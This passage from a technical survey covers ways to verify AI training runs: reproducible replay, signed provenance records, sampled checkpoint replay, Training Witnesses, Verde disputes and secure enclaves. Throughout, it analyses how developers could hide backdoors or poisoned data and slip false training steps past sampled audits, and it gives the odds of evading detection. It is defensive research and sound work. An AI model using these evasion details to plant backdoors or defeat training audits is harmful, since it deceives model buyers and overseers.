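Auditors would have to replay every step to fully justify Gensyn's claim. If a trainer swapped in poisoned weights at step 50,001 and trained honestly from then on, all the other steps would replay perfectly, so only an auditor who computed step 50,001 would notice. The expected digests are also public, so an auditor could report a match without computing anything, and a dishonest developer could pose as hundreds of auditors reporting matches. A buyer with a lot at stake would need to know who the auditors were or replay some steps themselves.

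A complete and honest replay would show that the starting weights came from the stated seed, 42, and that the run used only the stated data, in the stated order. The run used only about 89 percent of its dataset, and the replay would also show which documents those were, which the dataset's digest does not. Because the seed determines the selection, an author could work out whether a particular book was included, and at which step, without doing any training.

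But the replay would use RepOps, the same library that Gensyn used for training, so Thompson's argument applies. If someone had altered RepOps to change the gradients slightly whenever a certain phrase appeared in a batch, the trainer and all the auditors would compute the same altered weights, and their digests would match. Donaghy and colleagues describe RepOps as proprietary, so outsiders may not be able to inspect all of it. An independent team could write its own version from the published rules on rounding and the order of operations, then check that it produces the same bits, much as Wheeler proposed for compilers. Yang and colleagues showed that this is feasible even for a closed library by matching Nvidia's matrix multiplication.

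Auditors also depend on Gensyn to keep the right version of RepOps available. Gensyn has a separate tool for checking a model's answers, also built on RepOps. It warns that some records from older versions of the tool may fail the check in the current one. One update changed the exact output of a normalization routine. An auditor replaying Open-1B with a later version of RepOps could get a mismatch even if Gensyn had done nothing wrong.

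Matching digests also don't show that the code did what its developers intended. In an earlier attempt at the run, the 8-bit attention code wrongly computed some gradients as zero. The team noticed only when gradients elsewhere in the model began to grow, after about 116 billion tokens. If auditors had replayed that attempt, every digest would have matched, because their software would have computed the same wrong gradients.

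Gensyn fixed this and another fault before the released run. Donaghy and colleagues describe both faults, but the released run's digests would match even if they had not mentioned them. A developer's digests would also match if it trained ten versions and published only the most flattering one. Marin makes such selection harder to hide by publishing the plan and predicted loss of a large run near the start, so people would notice if the run disappeared.

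The audit also does not cover the content of the training data. Open-1B's dataset contains 332 million documents, mostly web pages, and someone could have planted a backdoor in a few of them before Gensyn collected them. Auditors could confirm that the model was trained on those documents, and would at least know which data to search if it later behaved strangely.

Finally, the audit covers only pre-training, and most people use models that have had further training. If a company fine-tuned Open-1B into a chatbot, its customers could trace the starting weights back to the first step of pre-training, but they would need separate evidence for the fine-tuning. The company could add a backdoor during fine-tuning in an afternoon without changing any of Gensyn's digests.

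## Signed records of how a model was made

Gensyn offers a training run for Open-1B that outsiders can repeat bit for bit, but few developers can do this, and most can offer only their own account of the training. They can sign that account and link it to the released files, which takes seconds or minutes and doesn't change the training. How much a reader can rely on the signed record depends on what it covers and who wrote it.

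### From the weights to a public log

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, runs the main project for signing models. The project's recommended method uses Sigstore, a signing service first built for open-source software. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe the process.

1. The publisher's software computes a digest of every file in the release. It splits very large files into pieces of one gigabyte and hashes the pieces in parallel.
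2. It writes the digests into a statement in the in-toto format, a standard for claims about software. The statement has a subject (the files and their digests), a predicate type (the kind of claim) and a predicate (the claim itself).
3. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as a Google or Microsoft one. The software creates a temporary pair of keys, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the public key to the account for about ten minutes. The software signs the statement and no longer needs the private key.
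4. The software sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, a public log that accepts additions but no changes. Rekor is a Merkle tree, so it can return a short proof that the entry is in the log.
5. A user who downloads the model recomputes the digests, compares them with the statement, and checks the signature, the account and the log proof.

Hashing takes up nearly all the time needed to sign a model. For the 2.3 terabytes of files published with Llama-3.1-405B, hashing took about 32 minutes and the remaining steps of signing took 0.6 seconds. Signing an 8-billion-parameter model took 1.5 seconds in total.

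Because the log is public, a publisher can search it for signatures that someone else made in its name. The protection also depends on Sigstore's own code. *No, not RSA-2048*, by the security company Chainguard, describes a flaw that gave anyone who stole a single login token permanent signing access, despite the short-lived certificates.

So far, OpenSSF's format covers only the identity of the files, not training. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) lists training data sources and hardware among the details to add later. These additions were still in preparation in July 2026, according to *Signing the Future* (OpenSSF, 2026), an interview with project lead Mihai Maruseac. Each signature file can hold only one predicate, so a model with a long history would need dozens of files. The next version should combine them,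 but the initial proposal puts one signature on each line, and somebody could delete a line unnoticed.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and publication. Insiders can also interfere during training. Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' training by tampering with a checkpoint from which the job then restarted. If the training software had signed each checkpoint when saving it and checked the signature before resuming, the failed check would have stopped the restart.

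### What the formats record

Several other formats describe how a file was made or what went into it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines a build provenance predicate that fits inside an in-toto statement. SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX are formats for bills of materials, which list a product's components, and both now have fields for AI models and datasets. C2PA, a standard first used to trace photographs and videos, can also describe models.

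| Format | Code | Configuration | Data | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSF model signature | Digests of any code in the release | Digests of any configuration files in the release | Digests of any data in the release | Nothing |
| SLSA provenance | Source version and build instructions | Parameters given to the build | Digests, if the builder lists the data as an input | Build service, environment variables, digests of libraries |
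| SPDX 3.0 | Software packages and versions | Hyperparameters | Training and test datasets, their size and origin | Libraries, energy use |
| CycloneDX | Software components and versions | Architecture and learning method | Names and descriptions of datasets | Libraries and, optionally, the steps of the workflow |
| C2PA | Digests of software files | Left to future guidance | Digests of datasets, base models and earlier checkpoints | Optionally, a signed report on the machine |

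Most of these fields are optional, and a developer can fill them in by hand. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) describes a tool that generates CycloneDX inventories of running systems, including training jobs. The tool marks each entry as declared, inferred or unresolved, so a reader can distinguish what the software detected from what somebody typed in.

Automatic lists can be incomplete as well. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) warns that dependency records, the lists of what a computation used, are often wrong, so a decision can rest on the result of a different computation. Even at its highest build level, SLSA expects only a best effort at listing every input. The missing input might be a minor library in ordinary software, but for a model it could be an extra folder of training text.

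AI agents now make some of the changes during training, and a commit doesn't show what an agent did or why. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a signed statement for each commit that records the models and tools the agents used, the person accountable, any human reviewers, and digests of the agents' session logs. The paper reports no trial of the design.

### An attestation for Larch-1B

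Suppose the developer of the invented Larch-1B signs the following statement. The layout is simplified, and real digests are longer.

```
 1  subject         larch-1b.safetensors   sha256 9f3c...e1
 2  predicate type  training record
 3  code            commit 4b7d20c
 4  configuration   larch_1b.yaml          sha256 71aa...05
 5  data            larch-corpus           sha256 c08e...9d
 6  seed            1234
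 7  start weights   random
 8  environment     container image        sha256 e55b...3a
 9  processors      8 x H100
10  steps           100,000, of 1 million tokens each
11  run             2 March to 5 March 2026
12  written by      Larch release team, 20 March 2026

    signed by the Larch release account
    logged on 20 March 2026
```

The signature proves that someone with access to the release account signed exactly these twelve lines, and the log entry proves that they did so by March 20.

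A user can check only line 1 against the download. If the digest in that line matches the file's digest, the statement refers to that exact file. Line 2 only specifies how the user's software should read the rest.

Lines 3, 4, 5 and 8 each identify something precisely. If the developer publishes the configuration file, anyone can check that it is the file identified in line 4. But the statement does not show that the run used these inputs unchanged, or that it used no others.

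Lines 6, 7, 9, 10 and 11 are only the developer's claims. For example, the developer could have started from another company's model and still written "random". Line 12 shows that people wrote the record two weeks after the run, probably from the experiment tracker and memory.

The signed record would not show that an engineer cut the learning rate to a third of its value at step 40,000. Every check succeeds even though line 4 has the digest of the original file and line 10 describes one unbroken run.

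C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* suggests a better arrangement, in which each checkpoint has its own record that lists the previous checkpoint and the training data. If the developer adds the configuration, Larch-1B would have two records:

| | First record | Second record |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random weights | Checkpoint 2d80...77 |
| Configuration | 71aa...05 | b19e...c4 |
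| Result | Checkpoint 2d80...77 | Released weights 9f3c...e1 |

The two configuration digests differ, so a reader can tell that the configuration changed at that checkpoint, and the files themselves would show the new learning rate. If the developer left out the first record, the second would start from a checkpoint with an unexplained origin. This works best if the training software writes a record at every launch, so that the engineer can't forget to. A dishonest developer could still discard both records and sign the single false one.

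### Who writes the record

SLSA's build levels grade this weakness. They were written for software, and the last column gives a rough equivalent for training.

| Level | What SLSA requires | Equivalent for a training run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | A model card with no provenance record |
| 1 | A record of how the file was built, which may be unsigned | The developer writes a record after the run |
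| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | A cloud company runs the job and signs the record |
| 3 | The service also isolates each build and keeps the signing key away from the build's own code | The developer's training code cannot reach the key or alter the record |

The Larch-1B statement is at level 1 despite its signature, because the developer wrote it. To produce a false record at level 3, a developer would have to deceive or compromise the service.

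Ordinary software reaches the higher levels fairly easily. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, explains that npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, accepts provenance only from builds on cloud-hosted machines, which the package's author doesn't control. A valid record still doesn't mean the file is safe. In December 2024 attackers compromised Ultralytics, a popular package for image recognition. The first malicious releases came out of the project's release process, with valid attestations. The attackers uploaded a later batch with a stolen token, and those releases had no attestations. The records didn't stop the attack, but investigators could use them to tell the two batches apart.

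Training clusters seldom work like software build services. Build services run short jobs on machines they delete afterwards, and GitHub stops jobs on its standard hosted machines after six hours. Large training runs last far longer, on clusters that the developer often owns or controls completely. The same company then runs the training, storage, logging software and signing keys, so there is no separate party to write the record.

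Engineers also need to intervene during training, as Meta's did with OPT-175B. A build service that forbade this would make large runs impractical. The service could instead accept each change as a new signed input, but it would have to block all other access to the cluster, including the direct logins that engineers use to diagnose faults.

Short fine-tuning jobs fit SLSA better, because a developer can submit the data and settings to a cloud service and wait for the result. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) note in *Atlas* that SLSA has begun to get some use for fine-tuning. A trustworthy record of the fine-tuning alone would help a buyer who is worried about a backdoor.

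### Atlas and the admission gate

Atlas, from Intel Labs, writes the record with software that the machine's operator can't easily alter. The training code runs inside a secure enclave. A program called the attestation client hashes everything that enters and leaves the pipeline and records changes to the settings during training. At the end, it signs the record with a key that the enclave generated. Each record includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can trace a model back through fine-tuning and training to the data. Atlas stores the records in an extended version of Rekor.

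Spoczynski and colleagues built a prototype of Atlas and used it to fine-tune two kinds of small language model, BERT and a reranker that sorts search results. The prototype added less than 8 percent to training time in every test, and saving earlier results cut verification time by up to half. They describe these measurements as preliminary. They argue from its design that Atlas resists tampering, but report no attempts to break it.

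The prototype's hardware guarantee comes from Intel's main processors and doesn't yet extend to graphics processors, where most training takes place. Spoczynski and colleagues also leave training runs that use several machines to future work. If Larch-1B's training had fitted within these limits, the client would probably have recorded the new learning rate at step 40,000. On eight H100s, the hardware would protect the record of the settings but not the calculations.

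Atlas produces records, and the admission gate of Tan and colleagues uses such records to screen models. A company would place the gate between public hubs and its own systems. Each incoming model would need a signed in-toto statement about its training and a CycloneDX inventory of its release, listing details such as file format, embedded code, scan results and required permissions. The gate would check this evidence, then allow, block or quarantine the model.

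In their worked example, a team downloads a checkpoint that has no signing identity and uses a format that can run hidden code when loaded. The gate scans the files, quarantines the model and lists what is missing. If the company also test-loads the model in isolation and sees suspicious network traffic, the gate blocks the model.

Tan and colleagues have not measured any of this. Their four-page paper sets out a plan to test the gate on compromised packages, malicious files from hubs and models with backdoors, and to measure delays and false alarms. They concede that subtle backdoors may need separate tests. The gate would check only that the training statement is authentic and complete enough for the company's policy, so the Larch-1B statement could pass despite the wrong configuration in line 4.

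### How many models carry signatures

A strict gate that requires signatures would quarantine most models on public hubs today. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 model repositories (0.21 percent) on Hugging Face, the largest hub. Meiklejohn and colleagues, drawing on that study and a later one, put the share below 2 percent in 2025. There seems to be no newer count. For comparison, *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.6 percent of 5.87 billion commits to software projects.

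Signed commits on Hugging Face are also hard to check independently. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reports that Hugging Face didn't publish its users' public keys, so outsiders had to rely on its own "verified" mark.

Signing is spreading faster where the hub handles it. According to CoSAI, every model that NVIDIA has published in its NGC catalog since March 2025 has an OpenSSF signature. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes an experiment with automatic signing at Kaggle, Google's hub. By July 2026, Kaggle's upload software was generating signatures. Maruseac said at the time that other hubs, training frameworks and download tools had yet to adopt the format.

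An automatic signature identifies the account that uploaded the files. If somebody downloads a Llama model, alters it and uploads it again, the new signature is valid under that person's name, so users have to check whose signature it is. None of these figures measures signed accounts of training, which must be rarer. Many developers make no claims about training that they could sign. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 Hugging Face models in which only 14 percent disclosed their training datasets.

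### Signed falsehoods

The main objection to signed records is that a valid signature doesn't show that a statement is true. Kainan and Hershman point out that it also doesn't show that the signer included every relevant fact. Cryptography can't fix either problem, because it operates on whatever the signer provides.

CoSAI accepts the objection and treats every record as a claim by a particular party. Its standard wording ends with "as attested by identity A", and users decide whether they trust A. If they learn that A lied, they can stop trusting A's other claims. The threat of losing trust matters more to a company with a reputation and regular customers than to an anonymous account that can start again under a new name. It also works only if someone discovers the lie, through a former employee, a lawsuit or a technical check. The signature makes being caught worse for the liar, but by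 itself it hardly increases the chance of that happening.

Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, argues that signing software seems pointless until somebody compromises a server. Training records similarly become useful in a dispute. Suppose an author sues Larch-1B's developer in 2027. The developer can't replace the dataset in line 5 with a cleaned version, because the log has contained the original digest since March 2026. If the developer deletes the statement from its website, the log entry remains.

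This protection begins only when the developer signs. Signing a statement two weeks after the training run only prevents later changes to what the developer chose to write that day. A dataset digest logged before the first training step is stronger evidence, because the developer can't choose the data to suit the finished model. But the developer could log digests of several datasets in advance and later reveal the most convenient one, so a verifier should search the log for every entry from the same account.

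Signed details can also contradict each other. Lines 9 to 11 imply that the run processed 100 billion tokens on eight processors in about three days. At six operations per parameter per token, that is 6 × 10²⁰ operations. Eight processors that each sustain 400 trillion operations a second would need about 52 hours, so the account is plausible. If the developer later told a regulator that the run had used 300 billion tokens, the same processors would have needed six and a half days, and one of the statements would have to be wrong.

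Signatures from several independent parties are stronger evidence than a longer statement from the developer. A dishonest developer who is careful can keep its own statements consistent, but would find it harder to make them agree with records that others hold, such as a cloud company's bill or a data supplier's signed digest.

Such comparisons work best for large quantities. They could show a government that a run used three times the declared computing power, but a few poisoned documents would not noticeably change the bill or the running time. A developer who added such documents to Larch-1B's training data could sign the same twelve lines, and the other records might not contradict those lines. To catch this, a verifier would have to recompute the training steps that used the poisoned documents. Because the developer had already signed digests of the data and checkpoints, it could no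 longer change either to fit the result.

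## Checking a run by replaying parts of it

To test a signed record, a verifier can take a checkpoint from it, repeat some of the training that supposedly came next, and compare the result with the following checkpoint. Most methods repeat only a sample of the run to save computation.

1. During training, the developer saves checkpoints at intervals, together with the order of the data and the settings used between them. This record is the run's transcript.
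2. The developer commits to the transcript by publishing the root of a Merkle tree built over it.
3. The verifier then chooses segments to check, using random numbers that nobody could have known before the commitment.
4. The developer hands over each chosen segment's data and its first and last checkpoints, with digests that prove they belong to the tree.
5. The verifier reruns the segment and compares the result with the recorded checkpoint.

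The verifier must choose the segments after the commitment, because a developer who knew the choice in advance could train honestly in those segments alone. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, add that each segment must start from the checkpoint where the previous one ended, and the last must end at the released weights. Otherwise a developer could pass with an honest transcript of a different model. The verifier can check both conditions by comparing digests.

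### Early methods, 2021 to 2023

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed using replay to settle disputes over stolen models. A thief has the final weights but not the checkpoints that led to them. Jia and colleagues argue that working backwards from the weights to a believable history would take at least as much computation as training the model.

In their method, the verifier first examines the starting weights. If the trainer says they were random, a statistical test checks whether they follow the stated distribution. A trainer who had actually started from another company's model would have to pass this test. If the weights came from an earlier model, that model needs its own proof.

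The verifier then reruns the segments in which the weights moved furthest, because a forged history is likely to contain large jumps. A segment passes if

‖W′ − W‖ ≤ δ

where W is the recorded checkpoint, W′ is the verifier's result, and the threshold δ allows for differences in rounding. The trainer doesn't have to change how it trains, but it must keep many checkpoints. For the invented Larch-1B, a checkpoint with optimizer state every 100 steps would take up 12 terabytes.

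Loose thresholds later allowed false transcripts to pass, as Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) note in *OVIG*.

Shavit applied replay to government rules on large training runs. A government may not even know that a run took place. Under Shavit's scheme, firmware on each AI chip would save a copy of the weights held in the chip's memory at random moments and log the copy's digest. The developer would have to produce a transcript that leads to each logged copy. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips to check the firmware for tampering, and governments would track chips from the factory to prevent secret stockpiles. To protect trade secrets, the replay would run on a cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connections.

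This verifier also faces a stronger opponent than the one Jia and colleagues assumed, a thief who wants to avoid the cost of training. A developer hiding a forbidden run has the true transcript and might pay for a second run's worth of computing to disguise it. Shavit left open how to prove that a transcript is the original. He suggested that developers commit to their data and settings before training, when they can't yet know which weights the chips will log.

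Choi and colleagues developed this suggestion into a method they call proof-of-training-data. The trainer has to compute the run's seed from the dataset:

s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r)

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the items in the dataset, and r is a short number the trainer picks so that it can run several experiments on the same data. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. If the trainer later claims a dataset that differs by even one character, the seed and the whole order change. The checkpoints will then fit the claimed order no better than a random one.

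To test the order without retraining, Choi and colleagues use a short-lived form of memorization. Just after a model has trained on a document, it predicts that document unusually well, and the effect then fades. They measure it as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out documents − loss on document d

For each checkpoint, the verifier computes M for 1 percent of the documents in the training segment before it. If the transcript is honest, M should be highest at that checkpoint. This held in tests on GPT-2 and on published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to one billion parameters. The pattern was clearer in larger models, but weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate was low. The tests would take about 1.3 percent as much compute as the training.

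The memorization test can expose invented checkpoints and skipped data, but not added data, because the verifier doesn't know which extra documents to look for. Replaying the segment that contains the added data can expose it. When Choi and colleagues added undeclared code equal to 5 percent of one segment's data, rerunning that segment revealed it. But a verifier has to pick the right segment, and a modest addition to a few segments might not make them look suspicious.

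The trainer also needs all the data in advance to compute the seed, so the method doesn't work for reinforcement learning, which produced K2-Horizon's five specialist models.

### How many false steps escape

Suppose a verifier checks each training step independently with probability p, and a check always exposes a false step. One false step escapes with probability 1 − p, two with probability (1 − p)², and k with probability

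(1 − p)ᵏ

The table shows what this means in practice.

| False steps in the run | Chance that a 1% check misses all of them | Share of steps to check for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% |
| 10 | 90% | 26% |
| 100 | 37% | 3% |
| 300 | 5% | 1% |
| 60,000 | Practically zero | 0.005% |

The formula doesn't depend on the length of the run. If 1 percent of the steps are checked, ten false steps are as hard to catch in a run of a million steps as in one of 100,000, but checking the longer run takes ten times as much computation.

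The learning-rate change in Larch-1B is easy to catch because the stated configuration is wrong for 60,000 steps. A verifier who replays five random steps has a 99 percent chance of picking at least one of them, and replaying it will produce a change to the weights three times as large as the recorded one. If the developer explains that the rate was lower from step 40,000, the verifier can replay the same step at the lower rate and get a match. Without an explanation, the verifier could find where the change began by repeatedly halving the range of steps, which would take about ten replays with a checkpoint every 100 steps.

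A check with a loose threshold could miss even this change. Nguyen and colleagues divide the gap between the two results by the distance the verifier's weights moved. For one Larch-1B step after the edit, the gap is two units and the distance is three, so the ratio is 0.67. Nguyen and colleagues set their thresholds by repeating parts of an honest run. For a type of image network whose calculations were not exactly repeatable, the thresholds ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, and the wrong learning rate would have passed at 0.84.

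Suppose somebody added undeclared text to ten steps of the Larch-1B run and then went back to the stated data. A 1 percent check would miss this about 90 percent of the time. In practice the odds of catching it are worse, because verifiers replay whole segments. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, a 1 percent check covers 10 segments out of 1,000. If all ten false steps are in the same segment, the check would miss them 99 percent of the time.

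Each Larch-1B step uses a million tokens, so ten steps have room for thousands of documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents had a similar effect on models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. If 250 documents were spread over 250 steps, a check of 1 percent of individual steps would miss all of them about 8 percent of the time. If they were packed into ten steps, the check would miss them about 90 percent of the time, although the poisoning might not work as well. If the documents are already in the dataset that the developer committed to, every step will replay correctly.

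The same arithmetic applies to Shavit's chip inspections. Training a model with about 10²⁵ operations over a year would take 314 of Nvidia's H100 processors. If a company owned 100,000 of them, inspectors would have to examine 771 a year for a 90 percent chance of finding one that had logged the run. Shavit estimates that finding such a run among ten million chips worldwide, each more powerful than an H100, would take about 232,000 inspections a year. That would require around 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

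### Measured results from 2026

If a share s of a run is false and the verifier draws n segments at random, the probability of missing the forgery is about (1 − s)ⁿ. Nguyen and colleagues tested this formula by training three types of small network, inventing part of each forged transcript, and drawing ten segments from each.

| Share of the run invented | Predicted to pass, at most | Passed |
|---|---|---|
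| 10% | 35% | 31–49%, depending on the network |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | None |

The highest figure, 49 percent, means that 22 of 45 runs passed the check. In 21 of them, none of the segments drawn for replay was invented. In the other, the segment drawn was only partly invented and passed because the threshold was loose. The results match the theory well, but the largest network had only 500,000 parameters, and the forgers made no special effort to get past the replay.

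Nguyen and colleagues also tried to spot the forgeries from logged statistics, such as loss and gradient size. Given one forged run and one honest run, their detectors picked out the forged one at most 56 percent of the time, barely better than chance. A verifier should therefore give little weight to plausible training logs unless someone has recomputed part of the run.

Their full method also takes a lot of computation, between 1.5 and 2.3 times as much as retraining, because the verifier first trains a reference model to learn what honest training looks like. Replaying the ten segments took less than a second and a half.

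Su and colleagues designed OVIG for companies that hire someone else to fine-tune a model. It compares gradients instead of weights to separate cheating from hardware noise. Before the job starts, somebody runs the same training on different types of processor and records how much the gradients differ. The hired provider then trains the model and commits to its checkpoints, and a committee replays random intervals. In tests with fixed settings on ten types of processor, the check wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5 percent of honest intervals. It caught every attack that Su and colleagues tried and added 14.3 percent to the computation, not counting the initial measurements. They don't claim to catch deviations too small to stand out in the gradients, and the system relies on most of the committee being honest.

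OVIG also makes up for a low chance of detection by requiring a deposit, which the provider loses if an audited interval fails. With a 10 percent chance of being caught, cheating doesn't pay if the penalty is more than nine times the gain. This should work well against a lazy provider, whose gain is roughly the cost of the computing it skipped. But a backdoor in a bank's model could be worth far more than any deposit, and the buyer can't estimate how much.

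### Training Witnesses

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) moves the checking onto the trainer's own machine. A protected program runs next to the training code, records every step, and replays a random 1 percent of steps while the data are still available. Outsiders can then check the record on one core of an ordinary processor. Because the replay uses the same hardware as the training, the program doesn't have to allow for differences between types of processor.

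Each step goes as follows.

1. The program records a short summary of the weights (the sketch), a hash of the optimizer state, and hashes of the batch.
2. The training code computes the step, and the program records a sketch of the new weights and a hash of the new optimizer state.
3. The program derives a random number from everything recorded so far. If the number falls below the chosen limit, it will replay the step. The trainer can't know this before the results are on record.
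4. For a replay, the program restores the old weights and optimizer state, runs the update code that the trainer committed to at the start, and compares the results. It also compares one randomly chosen weight directly.
5. It adds the hash of the previous record, signs the new one, and replaces the signing key.

The hashes link the records in a chain, so nobody can remove or alter a step without breaking every later link. The program also hashes every short run of consecutive tokens in the training text. An author could hash passages from a book and search the record for any steps at which the model trained on them, though a reworded passage wouldn't match.

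**The sketch.** Hashing all the weights at every step would slow down training, so the program multiplies each weight matrix θ by a fixed, much narrower matrix Q and keeps the result:

r = θQ

In the simplest case, a row has two weights and r is proportional to their sum. Weights of 3 and 5 give the same r as weights of 4 and 4, but changing only one weight always changes r. In general, if the sketch keeps l numbers for each row, a change to the weights that leaves the sketch the same must alter at least l + 1 weights in some row. Unlike a digest, the sketch changes only slightly when the weights change slightly. A verifier can therefore compute it from the released weights and find the matching step, even if a different processor rounds the arithmetic differently.

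**Two ways to cheat.** Liu and Sharma give a separate guarantee for each. A trainer could include false steps in the record. If the sketch changes whenever a step is false, k false steps escape with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, as before. But the trainer can see Q, and might look for a change that leaves the sketch the same. Only the directly compared weight could then expose it, so the guaranteed chance of detection per step falls to

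p × (share of weights changed)

Training on a false batch changes nearly all the weights, so this is close to p. If only 100 weights out of a billion change, it is one in a billion. The proof therefore gives almost no protection against very small, carefully designed changes, and the case against them depends on experiments.

A trainer could also record an honest run and release weights from elsewhere. The record contains an ordinary digest of each checkpoint that the trainer releases, so to avoid detection the trainer would need two different files with the same digest, and the chance of finding them is negligible.

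**Tests.** Liu and Sharma altered a 100-million-parameter model while trying to keep its sketch the same, but the sketch exposed every altered model they report. They also swapped, added and removed training text. Checking 1 percent of steps was nearly certain to detect the amounts that other research had found sufficient to poison a model, and the detection rates closely matched the theory. The false text in these tests was spread evenly over the run, and the formula does not predict near-certain detection for text packed into ten steps.

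They measured the added training time and memory use on models from 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the 2-billion-parameter model, split across two processors, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. At that rate, Larch-1B's 52 hours of computing would become about 62. The tests used at most two processors, so these figures might not hold for a cluster of thousands.

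The most important assumption is that the trainer can't tamper with the protected program, even though the trainer controls the machine it runs on, including the memory and storage. Liu and Sharma protect the program by scrambling its code and hiding the signing keys inside it. A trainer who extracted the keys could sign a perfect record of training that never happened, and no amount of random checking would reveal the forgery. Liu and Sharma had an AI agent running Kimi K3 try to forge a record, and it failed after eight hours. They acknowledge that this was not a full security audit, and a determined developer would have months. Their mathematical proof assumes a stronger, cryptographic form of protection, which they replaced to make the system faster.

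The verifier must also allow only one attempt per record. A trainer with 300 false steps has a 5 percent chance of escaping detection, so it could expect to succeed after about 20 tries. To prevent this, the verifier issues a one-time number at the start and treats an abandoned run as a failure. This rule would need adjustment for a run like OPT-175B's, which had many manual restarts.

The update code must be small, because a trainer could otherwise hide training data inside it. The record also begins with the starting weights and doesn't show how they were produced, so a buyer of a fine-tuned model would need a separate record of the original training.

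### When two trainers disagree

A buyer who worries about a ten-step edit could pay two trainers to do the same job. If the software is bitwise reproducible, two honest trainers end with identical digests, and a single false step in one of the runs will almost certainly produce a mismatch. Arun and colleagues designed Verde so that a referee with little computing power, such as the buyer, can then find out which trainer is wrong.

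Suppose trainers A and B both train Larch-1B and report different final digests.

1. Each sends the referee 100 digests, one for every 1,000 steps. The digests agree up to step 72,000 and differ at step 73,000.
2. Both trainers rerun those 1,000 steps and send a digest for every ten. The first difference is now between steps 72,410 and 72,420.
3. They rerun those ten steps and send a digest for each. They agree on the state after step 72,413 but not after step 72,414.
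4. Each trainer splits step 72,414 into its individual operations, such as matrix multiplications, and sends digests of every operation's inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first operation on which they differ.

Each trainer has repeated only about 1 percent of the run. How the referee can now settle the dispute depends on what differs. If the trainers describe different operations, the referee checks them against the model's specification. If they used different inputs, the referee asks for proof that the input came from the agreed checkpoint or from an earlier operation. If only the outputs differ, the referee repeats that one operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

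Verde's referee will accept the correct result if at least one trainer is honest. Random checks can't guarantee this, since checking 1 percent of the steps misses a single false step 99 times out of 100. Verde also takes much more computation, because both trainers have to complete the full run with reproducible arithmetic. In 2025, a one-billion-parameter Llama model took 67 percent longer to train this way on an Nvidia A100 and 374 percent longer on an older T4. Two trainers on A100s would therefore use more than three times the processor time of one ordinary run. The software then supported only one processor per trainer, a limit that Gensyn later removed for Open-1B.

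A company might accept this cost for a short fine-tuning job. For a run like K2-Horizon's, it would have to pay for a second cluster for months. The developer may also refuse to share its data with a competitor.

If both trainers are dishonest in the same way, their digests match and no dispute begins. If they give different false results, the referee can prove one of them wrong but will still accept the other. Arun and colleagues therefore want trainers who are unlikely to collude or to share a point of failure. For example, an intruder in one data center could add the same poisoned documents to the runs of two companies that rent machines there, even though the companies might look independent to the buyer.

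## Secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs for confidential runs

A verifier needs the data, the code and two checkpoints to replay a training step. Commercial developers usually keep all of these secret. A company won't hand its training data to a rival, and a developer may not want a foreign government to hold its weights. Shavit suggested a replay cluster that both sides trust. Two other methods leave this material with the developer. A secure enclave can produce a hardware-signed report on the software that did the training. A zero-knowledge proof can show that the stated pipeline produced the weights without revealing anything else.

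### A training job in a secure enclave

Cloud customers use secure enclaves to stop the owner of a machine from reading or altering the programs they run on it. When a developer uses an enclave to support a claim about training, the verifier must also distrust the developer, because the developer writes the training program and may own the machine. The verifier therefore needs to know exactly which program ran and that the developer could not influence it from outside.

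Suppose the developer of Larch-1B fine-tunes the model on private documents, using a server with eight Nvidia B200 processors. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how the hardware protects such a server. With a suitable training program, the job would go as follows.

1. The server's main processor starts a confidential virtual machine, a complete software system in encrypted memory. It hashes the software as it loads, and the resulting digest is the measurement.
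2. The graphics processors start in confidential mode. Each signs a report on its own state, and releases its encryption keys only after the chain of reports passes verification.
3. The training program hashes the starting weights, the configuration and the documents as it reads them, then trains the model.
4. The program hashes the finished weights and passes all these digests to the main processor, which signs them together with the measurement. The hardware keeps the signing key out of the developer's reach.
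5. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, and compares the measurement with that of a program whose source code they have read.

For the last comparison, the verifier must be able to compile the source code and get the same measurement. The training program therefore needs a reproducible build, even if the training itself isn't reproducible.

The documents stay encrypted outside the enclave, but the program can disclose chosen facts about them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) compares an enclave to a black box that hides everything except selected outputs. An author and a developer could agree on a program that searches the private documents for the author's book and adds only "found" or "not found" to the signed report.

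### AICert

AICert, the tool that Aguirre and Millet present, ties a model's weights to its training inputs with simpler hardware. It uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip on most server motherboards. The chip has registers that software can add to but can't set to a value of its choice:

new value = H(old value, new digest)

H is a hash function, so the final value depends on every digest and on their order.

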